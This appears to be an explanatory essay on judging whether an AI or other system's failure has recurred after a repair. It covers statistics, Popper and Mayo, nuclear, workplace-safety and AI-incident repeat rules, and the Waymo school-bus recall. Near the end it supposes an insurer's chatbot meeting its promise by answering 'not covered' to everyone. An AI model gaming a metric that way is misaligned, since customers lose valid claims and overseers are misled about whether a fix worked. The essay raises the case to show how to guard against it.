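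Even 61% may be too low, because the railway picked out Easter requests only after one of them had failed. Suppose that customers make 1,000 kinds of unusual request, and each kind fails on average 0.004 times in 100,000 sessions. In that many sessions, about four kinds will fail once by chance. Each will then seem to fail once in 100,000 sessions, which is 250 times its real rate. The railway could promise that none of the four would fail again in the next 50,000 sessions, repair nothing, and be right more than 99% of the time.

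A narrow claim can still be worth making if the railway tests the chatbot on the requests that customers rarely make. If 50 of the first 100,000 sessions included an Easter request and one of those failed, the failure rate for such requests was 2%. Engineers could send the repaired chatbot 1,000 of them in a day. They should expect 20 failures if nothing has changed, so seeing none would be as convincing as the result for wrong-day tickets in general.

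### A cause that only the claimant can identify

Now suppose the railway blames the 18 midnight tickets on the chatbot's clock, which changed the date too late. It corrects the clock and promises that this fault will not cause another wrong ticket. Over the next few months, several more passengers get midnight tickets for the wrong day. Like Mrs Lind, they know what went wrong but not why, so if the railway blames something other than the clock, they cannot show that it broke its promise.

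The railway needn't be dishonest. Engineers who believe they have corrected the clock will naturally look elsewhere for an explanation. The hospital in Yakima similarly trusted the modified Therac-25 and looked for other causes of its patient's injury.

We can calculate how much this weakens the claim. If the correction did nothing, the railway should expect the clock to cause nine midnight failures in the next 50,000 sessions. The table shows how many of these it would record as repeats, depending on how likely its engineers are to recognise the old cause each time.

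| Chance of recognising the old cause | Recorded repeats expected | Chance of recording none |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | About 1 in 8,000 |
| 50% | 4.5 | About 1% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 41% |
| 1% | 0.09 | 91% |
| 0% | 0 | 100% |

Engineers who recognise the cause only half the time would still almost certainly record a repeat. The claim becomes empty only if they rarely or never recognise it. But an outsider doesn't know which row of the table applies, and a wrong belief can affect every investigation in the same way. If the engineers are convinced the clock is fine, they may miss the cause all nine times, and then the last row applies even though they are competent.

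### A type redrawn after the later failure

The railway could avoid arguments about causes by promising that the chatbot will not sell another ticket for the wrong day. If the chatbot sells one to a school group a month later, the railway could say it had meant only tickets for individual passengers.

An excuse of this kind is nearly always available. Suppose the log records ten yes-or-no details of each session, each as likely to be yes as no and unrelated to the others. A new failure will match a given old one on all ten details an average of once in 1,024 times. In every other case, the railway can find at least one difference and say that the promise depended on it.

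The philosopher Karl Popper recognised this problem in scientific theories. In a passage reproduced in Alan Forrester's *Popper vs Conventionalism* (2017), he admits that anyone can evade a refutation by "changing ad hoc a definition". Since this breaks no rule of logic, he proposes that scientists decide not to do it.

In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper allows people to change a definition if the change is useful, but they must then treat the result as a new system and re-examine it from the beginning. He forbids "surreptitious alterations of usage".

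The railway may therefore narrow its promise to midnight trains, provided that it says so and restarts its count. The earlier sessions can't support the new promise, because the railway already knew their results when it chose the new type. If the next 10,000 sessions contain no midnight failures, that is only weak evidence of improvement so far, because the old rate would produce an average of 1.8 failures in that many sessions and a 17% chance of none.

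It might also dismiss the school group's ticket as an isolated glitch. But a promise that no further failure will occur is about particular events, so one well-documented ticket is enough to break it, even if nobody can make the chatbot repeat the mistake. Popper may seem to support the dismissal when he says that a few stray observations should not lead us to reject a theory, and that only a reproducible effect refutes it, but he was writing about theories that say what always happens.

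Critics can also redefine the type of mistake. If the railway promised only that midnight trains would be safe, a newspaper can't fairly say it broke that promise by giving a customer a ticket for the wrong station.

### A type too broad to say anything about the repair

Suppose next that the type is "the chatbot makes a mistake", and that the chatbot makes one of some kind in 2% of sessions. The railway should expect 1,000 mistakes in 50,000 sessions if the repair does nothing, and 980 if it removes every wrong-day ticket. Either way, at least one mistake is practically certain, so a promise of non-recurrence would fail, and its failure wouldn't show whether the repair worked.

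Counting the mistakes wouldn't help much either. A count that averages 1,000 typically varies by about 32 up or down, which is more than the 20 tickets the repair could remove.

Few companies would promise that a chatbot will never make another mistake, but their critics may define "the same mistake" that broadly. A newspaper could correctly write in any week that a railway's chatbot "has failed again" without finding out whether the railway had fixed the fault it said it had fixed.

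This type seems to have an advantage. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) describes a good scientific theory as a prohibition and holds that the more it forbids, the better. "No further mistakes" forbids more than "no further wrong-day tickets", which in turn forbids more than "no further Easter mistakes". If the chatbot made no mistakes for a year, that would be impressive. But forbidding more makes a claim better only if the claim has some chance of being true, and everyone knows in advance that this one is false.

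The best type of mistake for judging the repair is therefore one that used to happen often and should happen rarely or never if the repair works. Wrong-day tickets are such a type. Easter mistakes are not, because there was only one, and neither are mistakes of every kind, because many would still happen even if the repair worked.

### When every failure is a new type

If the failures continue after a repair, the railway may point out that none of them repeats an earlier one. How impressive that is depends on how often failures used to repeat. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a simple way to estimate this while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War:

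chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / failures seen

This is because a past failure picked at random, had it happened last, would have been new only if no other failure shared its type. The share of failures for which this is true is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of failures.

Suppose the railway sorts its 40 wrong-day tickets by the kind of request. It finds 18 for midnight trains, 12 for "next Friday", six for return journeys, and four kinds that occurred once each, including the Easter request. The estimate is 4/40, or 10%. Other ways of sorting the same tickets give very different results:

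| How the railway sorts the 40 tickets | Types | Types seen once | Estimated chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong-day tickets together | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| By kind of request | 7 | 4 | 10% |
| By the exact wording of the request | 40 | 40 | 100% |

Under the first rule, every wrong-day ticket after the first is a repeat. Under the last, no mistake ever recurs, so the railway could truthfully announce after each failure that this particular mistake had never happened before, and later that it had not happened again, while the chatbot went on selling as many wrong tickets as ever.

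Suppose five wrong-day tickets follow the repair and none repeats an earlier type. If the railway sorts by kind of request, the chance of this would be only about 1 in 100,000 if the repair had changed nothing, so this is good evidence that the railway removed some of the old kinds of failure. If the railway sorts by exact wording, the same result was certain either way, so it isn't evidence of anything.

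Record-keeping can have the same effect without anyone choosing narrow types. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, use the estimate to decide whether software is ready for release. They warn that public defect lists often have one entry per defect, however many users encountered it. Every type then appears once, so the estimate is 100% even if a thousand people encountered the same defect. To use the method, a company has to record the repeats.

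The number we divide by also changes what the estimate means. Four of the railway's failure types occurred only once. Dividing four by the 40 failures gives the chance that the next failure will be of a new type, while dividing it by the 100,000 sessions gives the chance that the next session will produce a new type of failure, which is 4 in 100,000.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) makes the second calculation for a fuzzer, comparing testing to an ecologist's search for new species. Böhme ran AFL, one of the fuzzers that Klees and colleagues tested, on a program for reading images. He defined a "species" as a path through the program, together with whether it ended in a crash. After 12 hours, 447 of the paths had occurred exactly once in 63.6 million inputs, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was about 8 in 10 million. AFL had found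 no crashes. Any crash would have counted as a new species, so Böhme takes these figures as upper limits on the chance that the next input would cause a crash.

He could do this because he had defined a species before the test began. His figures also apply only to inputs like those AFL generates. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that the figures depend on the fuzzer's random choices and not on how people use the program, so they don't measure how often a user would meet a new defect.

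The estimate is rough when there are few failures. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's mean squared error is about 0.61/*n* in the worst case, where *n* is the number of failures. For 40 failures, that means a typical error of about 12 percentage points, larger than the railway's estimate of 10%. It is harder still to keep the error small relative to a small probability. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) reports that this relative error may not shrink to zero as observations increase without limit, unless the rare types thin out in a regular way.

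Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call the estimate an upper bound, but it is an upper bound only on average. They simulated a program with 20 equally common defects. From 25 reports, the average estimate was 29.3%, slightly above the true average of 27.7%. But the estimate fell below the true value in 47% of runs, so a company that treated its own figure as a safe limit would often have been too optimistic.

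### The circle between explanation and type

When people define types by cause, new types can appear without anyone trying to make them narrow. The process goes like this:

1. A failure occurs, and investigators name a cause.
2. They define the type as failures with that cause, and repair it.
3. Another failure occurs. They investigate and name a different cause.
4. Since the causes differ, the second failure belongs to a different type, and the first type has not recurred.
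5. They take the absence of a recurrence as evidence that the first explanation was right and the repair worked.

The last step is circular. The first type of failure counts as not having recurred only because of the second explanation, and the investigators may have looked for a second explanation only because they trusted the first. If the railway's real problem is one undiscovered fault unrelated to the clock, its records may show the same series of failures, each with its own explanation and none counted as a repeat.

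Sometimes the second failure does have a new cause, as when Anthropic's word-picking bug seemed to return in 2025, so a new explanation is not suspicious in itself. But if every failure gets a new explanation, the number of repeats stays at zero whether the explanations are right or wrong, so it can't be used to test them.

Popper met a similar pattern in 1919, when he described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler. Adler explained it by feelings of inferiority, although he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that this case had presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold. The earlier cases may have been no sounder than this one, since Adler had interpreted them all using the theory they were supposed to confirm.

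Popper also imagined a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler's theory could explain both men's actions by a need to prove that they dared to do them. Popper thought the theory was weak because no behaviour could count against it, though Adler's admirers saw its ability to fit every case as a strength. He contrasted it with Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity would bend starlight, which astronomers could have refuted during the eclipse of 1919.

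Explanations of failures need not be as flexible as Adler's. Popper accepts a new assumption meant to save a theory if it makes the theory easier to refute, and rejects one that makes it harder. The railway might say that the chatbot sold the wrong ticket after the Easter request because its calendar has no moving holidays. This explanation predicts that requests for Whitsun will also go wrong, and anyone can test this by making one. If the railway says only that "unusual conditions" confused the chatbot, the explanation makes no prediction that anyone could check.

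Popper's test does not catch every empty claim. One wrong ticket would refute "No further Easter mistakes", but the claim is still empty because it would probably have survived even if the repair had failed. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed Popper's idea in a way that covers this case. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she calls a test of a claim severe to the extent that it would probably have revealed flaws in the claim if there were any.

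Mayo (2004) had already applied this to the absence of errors. We have a good indication that an error is absent if a test would very probably have detected it if it were present, and did not. If the repair did nothing, the railway's 50,000 sessions had a 39% chance of revealing another Easter mistake, so they were a weak test for one. Their chance of revealing another wrong-day ticket was almost 100%. If the engineers can always name a new cause, their record has no chance of showing a repeat. *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014) makes the general point that people who have decided in advance that a hypothesis will pass are not taking evidence seriously.

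Not all statisticians accept Mayo's approach, and many prefer the Bayes factor, which compares how probable the results are under two hypotheses. If we compare a perfect repair with a useless one, the factor is about 485 million for the 50,000 sessions without a wrong-day ticket, but only 1.6 for the same sessions without an Easter mistake. By either approach, the narrow claim has almost no support here.

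They can disagree if the railway watches its results and stops counting when they look good. Mayo (2025) objects that a Bayes factor does not account for such decisions. Her critics agree that it does not, but they do not consider this a defect. Mayo thinks it matters because a useless repair might also have looked good at some point. The railway can avoid the dispute by fixing the number of sessions in advance.

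The railway can partly avoid the circularity by also counting all wrong-day tickets, whatever their cause. If the clock caused the 18 midnight failures and the correction worked, the number expected in 50,000 sessions falls from 20 to 11. If the explanation was wrong, the expected number stays at 20, and a count of 11 or fewer would occur only about 2% of the time. This comparison doesn't require agreement on what caused the later failures. But it works only because the clock supposedly caused almost half of the failures. For a cause behind a single failure, the expected number would fall from 20 to 19.5, which is too small a change to detect.

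### Finding the cause without waiting for the failure

A claim about a cause can be tested if someone can detect the cause independently of the failure. For example, in the 1840s Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. Worrall counts this among the changes that scientists accepted and that seem to be success stories. Astronomers could look for the planet itself, and in 1846 they pointed a telescope at the place Le Verrier had calculated and found Neptune.

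The search could also have failed. Le Verrier later explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, by proposing a planet he called Vulcan, and nobody ever found it.

The insurance office can look for the cause of Mrs Lind's June letter just as directly. The cause was an outdated address list, which anyone with access can compare with the changes of address that customers have reported. Suppose the office finds that staff failed to enter 3% of the reported moves, and introduces a new procedure. It then checks the next 500 reported moves and finds every one on the list. If the procedure had changed nothing, the office would have expected to find about 15 missing, and the chance of finding none would have been less than one in a million.

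This is a much stricter test than waiting for letters to go to the wrong address. A dormant fault is often easier to count than the failures it occasionally produces. If the office writes to only ten of those 500 customers the following month, there is a 74% chance that all ten letters will be correctly addressed even under the old procedure.

It also removes the circularity. If another letter goes to an old address, the office can't defend its claim by blaming the postman, because an outside auditor can check the list to see whether the entry was out of date. The office has to keep a copy of the list as it stood on the day it sent the letter, because somebody may correct the entry before the auditor arrives.

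The March letter is different. Suppose the office blames a lapse of concentration for the clerk's typing 71 instead of 17, sends the clerk on a course, and promises that lapses of concentration will not misdirect another letter. Nobody measured the clerk's concentration in March, so the only evidence of a lapse was the error it was supposed to explain. When the clerk mistypes another number in November, the office can call it a lapse or blame a sticky key or an unclear form. Nothing else in the records favours one explanation over the others, so the promise can't be tested.

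The office could replace the explanation with one that leaves traces besides the error itself. If the office says the clerk made the error because the telephone rang, it can check the telephone log for a call at that moment. It can then compare error rates for addresses typed during calls and at quiet times, and should drop the explanation if the rates are the same. This comparison tests a narrower cause than a lapse of concentration, because people also lose concentration when no telephone rings.

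It can be hard to tell whether a cause is impossible to check or whether nobody has yet thought of a way. Popper's example of an untestable rescue came from physics. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to find an effect that the Earth's motion was supposed to have on light. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that moving objects shrink slightly along their direction of travel, by just enough to hide the effect. Popper wrote that the suggestion had no falsifiable consequences, but he later accepted the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum's objection that it had some. He still thought it less testable than Einstein's theory of relativity. A claim about a cause that nobody can check today may become testable later, but until then, the absence of a repeat doesn't support it.

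## Written rules for deciding what is a repeat

A recurrence criterion is a rule, set in advance, for deciding whether a later failure counts as a repeat. It prevents people from claiming that a mistake has not recurred when their definition of the mistake is too narrow, too broad, changed afterwards or tied to a cause that only they can identify. Nuclear regulators, workplace-safety tribunals and AI incident editors have written rules about repeats, mostly to decide what people should report or how heavily to fine them.

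### Nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires companies to find the cause of any significant quality problem and take corrective action "to preclude repetition". This requirement appears in *§ 71.133 Corrective action* for the transport of radioactive material, *§ 72.172 Corrective action* for the storage of spent fuel, and Criterion XVI for power plants.

None of these rules defines repetition. Suppose a company receives cracked bolts because its supplier's furnace was too hot. The supplier fixes the furnace, but a year later more bolts crack because the steel is impure. The company's corrective action failed if "repetition" means cracked bolts, but succeeded if it means cracked bolts from an overheated furnace. The company must find the cause, which suggests the second reading, but it must also prevent the "condition" from returning, which suggests the first.

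The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *NEA News* (2003), a magazine from an intergovernmental body, gives a fuller definition. An event with actual or potential importance for safety is recurring if it meets three conditions:

1. It is the same as an earlier event in the nuclear industry, or very similar in important respects.
2. It has "the same or similar cause(s)".
3. Experience had already pointed to a corrective action, but nobody specified it adequately, or the responsible organisation did not carry it out in time.

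This rule requires events to match in both surface features and cause, and adds a third condition, a failure to learn. Read literally, it excludes an event that recurs after a well-specified and prompt repair. If every repair that didn't work is counted as inadequately specified, the third condition excludes very little.

The earlier event can be from any plant in the world, so an event can count as recurring even the first time it happens at a particular plant. The agency's early example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A similar event about 18 months before had no serious consequences, but that reactor was running at only 9% power. Between 1980 and 1996, reactors also lost their cooling more than 20 times while they were shut down and partly drained, despite many warnings from regulators.

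The word "similar" still doesn't settle how broad the category is. The agency treats seven blockages of cooling water by clams, barnacles, shrimps and other marine life as one recurring event, although a treatment that kills clams might not keep out shrimps. Its list of nine recurring events includes the rupture of a steam generator tube, which is fairly narrow, and "system level failures due to human factors", which could cover a great deal. The agency also admits that no rigorous procedure exists for finding repeats. Detection depends largely on what the analyst knows and remembers.

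Companies that run sites for the US Department of Energy use a test based on trends. With *Categorizing Recurring Events and Conditions*, a worksheet from their association, EFCOG, they first decide whether events are "similar in nature", which can mean having similar causes or merely falling under the same reporting rule. They then check whether the trend is worsening, or the rate is stable but unacceptable. If either is true, they assess the risk, for example whether the events could lead to something worse or show that earlier corrective actions failed. EFCOG's *Determination of a Recurring Event Through Trend Analysis* presents the same questions as a flowchart.

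Suppose forklift trucks at one of these sites hit the shelves twice every quarter. If the managers consider that rate acceptable, the eight collisions in a year are not a recurring event. If the quarterly figures are two, two, three and five, the worksheet goes on to ask about the risk. (Its glossary confuses matters by defining a worsening trend as "an unacceptable or undesirable pattern", which doesn't require anything to get worse.)

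This may be a sensible way to decide which problems need a special report, but it would be a poor test of whether a promise was kept, because managers could avoid counting a recurrence by tolerating the failures. EFCOG's *Recurring Event or Condition Worksheet*, which describes how contractors have used the test, says the decision still depends on "the tolerance level of individuals/contractor management". It adds that a contractor and the department sometimes disagree about the result.

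The department's order requires contractors to look for repeats at least every quarter, review at least the previous 12 months, and include events too minor to report individually. A promise could include the same requirements, so that a failure the company has dismissed as trivial each time can still show up as a pattern.

### Repeat violations at work

American workplace-safety law needs a clear rule because an employer who repeats a violation faces a much higher maximum fine. The best-known test comes from *Potlatch Corporation* (1979), a dispute over labels in a sawmill. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears employers' challenges to safety citations, decided the case. According to an appeals court opinion published by Justia, this was the first time the commission's members had agreed on a definition.

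In February 1975 the sawmill received a citation because electrical boxes, transformers and other equipment had no clear labels. In November an inspector found unlabelled push buttons on the control panel of a machine for smoothing wood. The company argued that this was a different violation, since nearly all the earlier equipment supplied power and the panel controlled only one machine. A judge found no repeat because nobody had shown that the two violations created the same hazard. The commission reversed his decision because the safety standard required labels on all electrical equipment, and the company had received notice of this in the first citation.

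Under the commission's test, a violation is repeated if there was already a final order against the same employer for a "substantially similar violation". If both violations break the same standard, the commission presumes they are similar, but the employer can produce evidence that they are not. This is hard when the standard is specific, like the one about labels, but easier when it is general. For example, one rule requires protective equipment wherever conditions are hazardous. If an employer broke it once by letting people work at a height without safety belts, and again by letting someone drive an earthmover without a seat belt, the commission would accept that the violations are different.

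Violations of different standards can also be substantially similar. In the commission's example, workers paint from an unguarded scaffold, where they could fall 20 feet, and later use it to change light bulbs. Different standards apply because painting counts as construction and changing bulbs does not, but it would be absurd to say the employer had not repeated the violation.

This is a form of surface grouping, because the commission compares the conditions and hazards, not why the employer left them uncorrected. The time between the violations, the distance between the sites and a change of supervisor do not affect whether the second violation is a repeat, though they may affect the fine. The first order must be final before the second violation occurs, so that the employer has had notice.

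Other rules would count the same violations differently. The National Safety Council's *OSHA and Repeat Violations* describes an early policy under which a repeat had to break exactly the same standard, in the same local office's area, within three years. In *Jones & Laughlin Steel Corporation v. Marshall*, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, restates its view that two violations are not enough and that there must be several, showing that the employer flouted the standards. Suppose a firm leaves a saw unguarded in Pittsburgh and another in Newark five years later. The second violation is a repeat under the commission's test if the first led to a final order, but it is not a repeat under the early policy or the appeals court's rule.

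The case for the stricter view is that, without it, a single earlier violation might turn any second one into a repeat, "no matter how unrelated". The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission recounts this worry in another decision. Requiring substantial similarity addresses the worry only if the commission enforces the requirement. The commission may have become more demanding since 1979. The American Staffing Association reports in its employer guide, *How to Reduce Risk of an OSHA Repeat Citation*, that a later ruling made repeats harder to prove.

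American courts also use substantial similarity to decide whether a jury may hear about earlier accidents. Suppose a painter sues a manufacturer because the top rung of a ladder snapped. A judge would probably admit evidence that the top rung had snapped on another ladder of that model, but not evidence that someone had slipped off one on icy ground. Courts often require less similarity if the painter is using earlier accidents only to show that the manufacturer had been warned than if she is using them to prove that the ladder was dangerous.

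### AI incidents

The AI Incident Database has a narrower definition, which requires a match in both cause and appearance. According to McGregor and colleagues, a new incident is a "variant" of a known one if it "shares the same causative factors, produces similar harms, and involves the same intelligent systems".

The numbering scheme has three parts: the organisation that assigned the number, the incident and the variant. AIID:900.4, for example, would be the fourth variant of incident 900 in the AI Incident Database, and a count of incidents alone would miss it. Another country's database could use its own prefix. A number without a variant refers to the original incident, so older citations remain valid.

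The definition is hard to apply because outsiders seldom know what caused an AI failure. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) labelled 41 incidents from the database with the system's goal, its technology and the technical causes of the failure. They marked 51% of the labels as "potential". The share was presumably higher for labels for causes alone, since a system's goal is nearly always known.

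They also assigned an average of 3.8 technical causes to each incident, and the definition of a variant doesn't specify whether all of them must match. If poor lighting and biased training data contributed to one misidentification, and poor lighting and a damaged camera contributed to the next, editors could reasonably disagree about whether the second is a variant. The definition also doesn't specify whether a model is still the same system after an update.

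Laws on reporting AI incidents have focused on which events are serious enough to report. Sidhu and colleagues quote two definitions, one from the European Union's AI Act and one from California's SB 53 that New York's RAISE Act has adopted. Neither includes a rule for deciding when a second event repeats the first. The European definition covers deaths and other serious harms, while California's also includes some events that only increase the risk of a catastrophe.

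The European Commission's draft reporting form has fields for the dates when an incident started and ended but, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, does not define them. The choice of definition could change how many incidents are counted. Suppose an AI system wrongly stops several families' benefits on 1 May. The authority repays them all by 10 May, another family loses its benefits on 15 May, and engineers correct the system on 20 May. The 15 May loss is part of the first incident if an incident ends when the system is corrected, but a new incident if it ends when the harm has been put right.

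### Two accidents under five rules

The differences are easier to see if we apply each rule to the same accidents, even if they fall outside its field. Suppose a warehouse robot runs over a worker's foot in March because dirt has covered its sensor. The company tells its staff to clean the sensors every day, and they do. In June the robot runs over another worker's foot. The table shows whether the June accident is a repeat under each rule if a software error caused it, and if dirt caused it again despite the cleaning.

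| Rule | Groups by | Software error in June | Dirt again in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC's "preclude repetition" | Not specified | A repeat if the condition is "robot runs over a foot" | A repeat |
| Nuclear Energy Agency | Appearance and cause | Not a repeat | Not a repeat if the cleaning instructions were adequate |
| Energy Department contractors | Appearance or cause | Only if the trend or rate is unacceptable | Only if the trend or rate is unacceptable |
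| Workplace safety | Appearance | Probably a repeat if March led to a final order | A repeat if March led to a final order |
| AI Incident Database | Appearance and cause | Not a repeat | A repeat |

If the company had promised in March that the accident would not happen again, it could find a rule here under which it had kept that promise in either case. The promise would be testable only if the company had also said in March which rule it would use.

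### A criterion for one failure

Suppose Mrs Lind's insurance company now has a chatbot on its website. In September she asks it whether her home insurance will cover a burst pipe while she is away for six weeks. It answers yes, but since April the policy has covered absences of no more than 30 days. Engineers find that the chatbot sometimes takes its answers from last year's policy booklet, which allowed 60 days. Staff check all 4,000 answers it has given about cover since April and find that 20 of them, or 0.5%, confirmed cover that the policy excludes.

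The engineers remove the old booklet. On 31 October the insurer publishes a claim that this failure will not recur, together with the following criterion:

| Field | What the insurer writes | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The chatbot tells a customer that a policy covers something which the policy in force that day excludes | Dismissing a wrong answer because it has a new cause |
| Suspected cause, and how to detect it | The chatbot consulted an old booklet; a log records which booklet it used for each answer | Blaming a different cause without evidence |
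| System | The chatbot on the website and in the app, including any version released during the period | Calling an updated chatbot a different system |
| Exposure | At least 2,000 answers about whether something is covered, all of them checked | Claiming success when hardly anyone has used it |
| Period | 1 November to 31 January | Stopping the count while it looks good |
| Who decides | Two claims handlers who do not work on the chatbot; if they disagree, an outside lawyer | Letting the chatbot's developers judge their own repair |
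| Unclear cases | If even the lawyer can't decide, the result is "undecided" and the insurer publishes the answer | Leaving awkward cases out of the count |

Because the insurer publishes the criterion before 1 November, neither it nor its critics can redraw the type after a failure.

This type of mistake is common enough for the test to be informative. If the repair did nothing, the insurer should expect ten wrong promises of cover in 2,000 answers, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 20,000. If customers ask fewer than 2,000 questions by the end of January, the result is "undecided" unless a wrong answer has already disproved the claim.

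The type and the suspected cause get separate verdicts. The claims handlers judge each answer without seeing the log, so a convenient explanation can't influence them. The engineers then look up which booklet the chatbot used, with three possible findings of interest:

- If the answer was wrong and came from an old booklet, both the failure and the fault have returned.
- If the answer was wrong but came from the current booklet, the failure has returned from another cause. The insurer has broken its promise, though the repair may have worked.
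- If the answer was right but came from an old booklet, the fault has returned without causing a failure, perhaps because that part of the policy had not changed.

The last finding doesn't break the promise, but it gives the insurer an early warning, because a program can search the log for old booklets in seconds, while the claims handlers need months to finish. If the log entry for a wrong answer is missing, the insurer must assume that the old booklet caused it. The commission in *Potlatch* similarly left it to the employer to produce evidence that two violations were different.

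### What strictness costs

The most obvious drawback is time. If the two claims handlers each spend three minutes on an answer, checking 2,000 answers takes them 200 hours in total. The insurer could check fewer, but if it checked only 200, a repair that did nothing would still have a 37% chance of showing no failures.

A strict criterion can also condemn a good repair. Suppose the engineers have removed 98% of the problem, so that the rate of wrong answers falls from 0.5% to 0.01%. There is still an 18% chance of at least one in 2,000 answers, and one is enough to break the promise. The insurer could instead announce in advance that it will allow one wrong answer but not two:

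| | No wrong answers allowed | One wrong answer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a useless repair passes | About 1 in 20,000 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| Chance that the good repair fails | 18% | 2% |

Allowing one repeat makes the test much fairer to the engineers and hardly easier for a useless repair to pass. But the insurer could then say only that such failures have become rarer, not that they won't happen again. If a customer could lose her house because of one wrong answer, the stricter promise may be worth making despite the risk of breaking it.

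Unclear cases could also prevent a verdict. If the policy is worded so ambiguously that even the lawyer can't classify one answer in 1,000, the insurer should expect two such answers in 2,000. The chance of at least one would be 86%, so the result would usually be "undecided" even if the repair were perfect. The insurer can reduce this risk by clarifying the worst passages before November, or by writing down how the reviewers should read them.

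When the type is precise, engineers can also avoid that failure by causing others. The insurer couldn't claim success by having the chatbot tell customers who ask about cover to telephone the office, because those replies wouldn't count towards the 2,000 answers. But if the chatbot told every customer "not covered", it would never wrongly promise cover, and the insurer would keep its promise while turning away people with valid claims. To prevent this, the insurer needs a second criterion for wrong refusals, and its claims handlers have to look for both kinds of mistake.

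The criterion can't reflect anything the insurer learns after October. In December, for example, the engineers may discover that the chatbot also quotes last year's prices, which come from the same old booklet but do not concern cover. A new type of mistake needs a new count, as with the railway's midnight trains, so the insurer can publish a separate criterion for prices while the first one runs until the end of January.

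## A disputed repeat: Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses

Waymo and its critics had not agreed on such a criterion when the company's robotaxis kept passing stopped school buses after a software fix. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Texas law requires drivers approaching a school bus to stop, and stay stopped, while it shows its stop signals. These are flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus while children get on or off. Cameras on the buses recorded Waymo's cars breaking this law before and after the fix. Whether the cars repeated the same mistake depends partly on what Waymo had fixed.

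### The fault behind the recall

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a school bus that had its lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near the children getting off, and down the other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. In its opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, given that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

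Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA on 10 December. The company designs its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August, which Waymo installed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predict other road users' behaviour. After this change, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way.

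We could call the older behavior of making way a dormant fault that the new release activated, or we could call the change in prediction the fault. Waymo's remedy changed the older behavior, so that making way for a bus no longer takes priority over staying still while the bus shows its stop signals.

Waymo installed this update in stages between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, but it was a formality because Waymo owns all of them and had already updated them. The update also made other changes to how the cars behave around school buses, so even if the violations had stopped at once, outsiders could not have told which change was responsible.

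The recalled fault does not seem to explain every time the cars passed a stopped school bus. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, all for events between 25 September and 14 November. By 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations there alone. At least seven of those must have had another cause, had a cause Waymo had not identified, or led to no citation.

Some violations also seem to predate the fault. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in that city since May, while Waymo dates the first event caused by the fault to 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the fault while studying an increase in such events, which suggests that some had happened before.

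### More violations in Austin

The Austin district's lawyers complained to Waymo on 20 November of 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week, in a letter titled *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). In one violation, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to assure the district that software updates were in place to resolve the issue. The lawyers demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused and said it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

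If "the issue" was that cars passed stopped buses, the five violations show that Waymo's assurance was wrong. They are weaker evidence that the new software failed, because Waymo only began installing it on 5 November and some of the five cars may still have been running the old version.

That excuse does not apply to violations after 17 November. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed the updates had made the cars "better than human drivers" in this respect. But the total in Austin kept rising. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* (2025) quotes the district's spokesperson as saying Waymo had received its 20th citation by 1 December.

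In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the outlet's article, puts the total at 24 by mid-January. Education Week (2026) gives a total of 23 and reports that the violations continued after the recall.

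On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a company's remedy for a recalled defect was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the regulator as writing that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. NHTSA has not found that the fix failed, and it still has to establish what caused the later incidents. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the query was still open on 20 November. Waymo had just filed two other recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over manual traffic control. These would count as repeats of the school bus mistake only if that mistake were defined as broadly as "a Waymo car mishandles a traffic situation".

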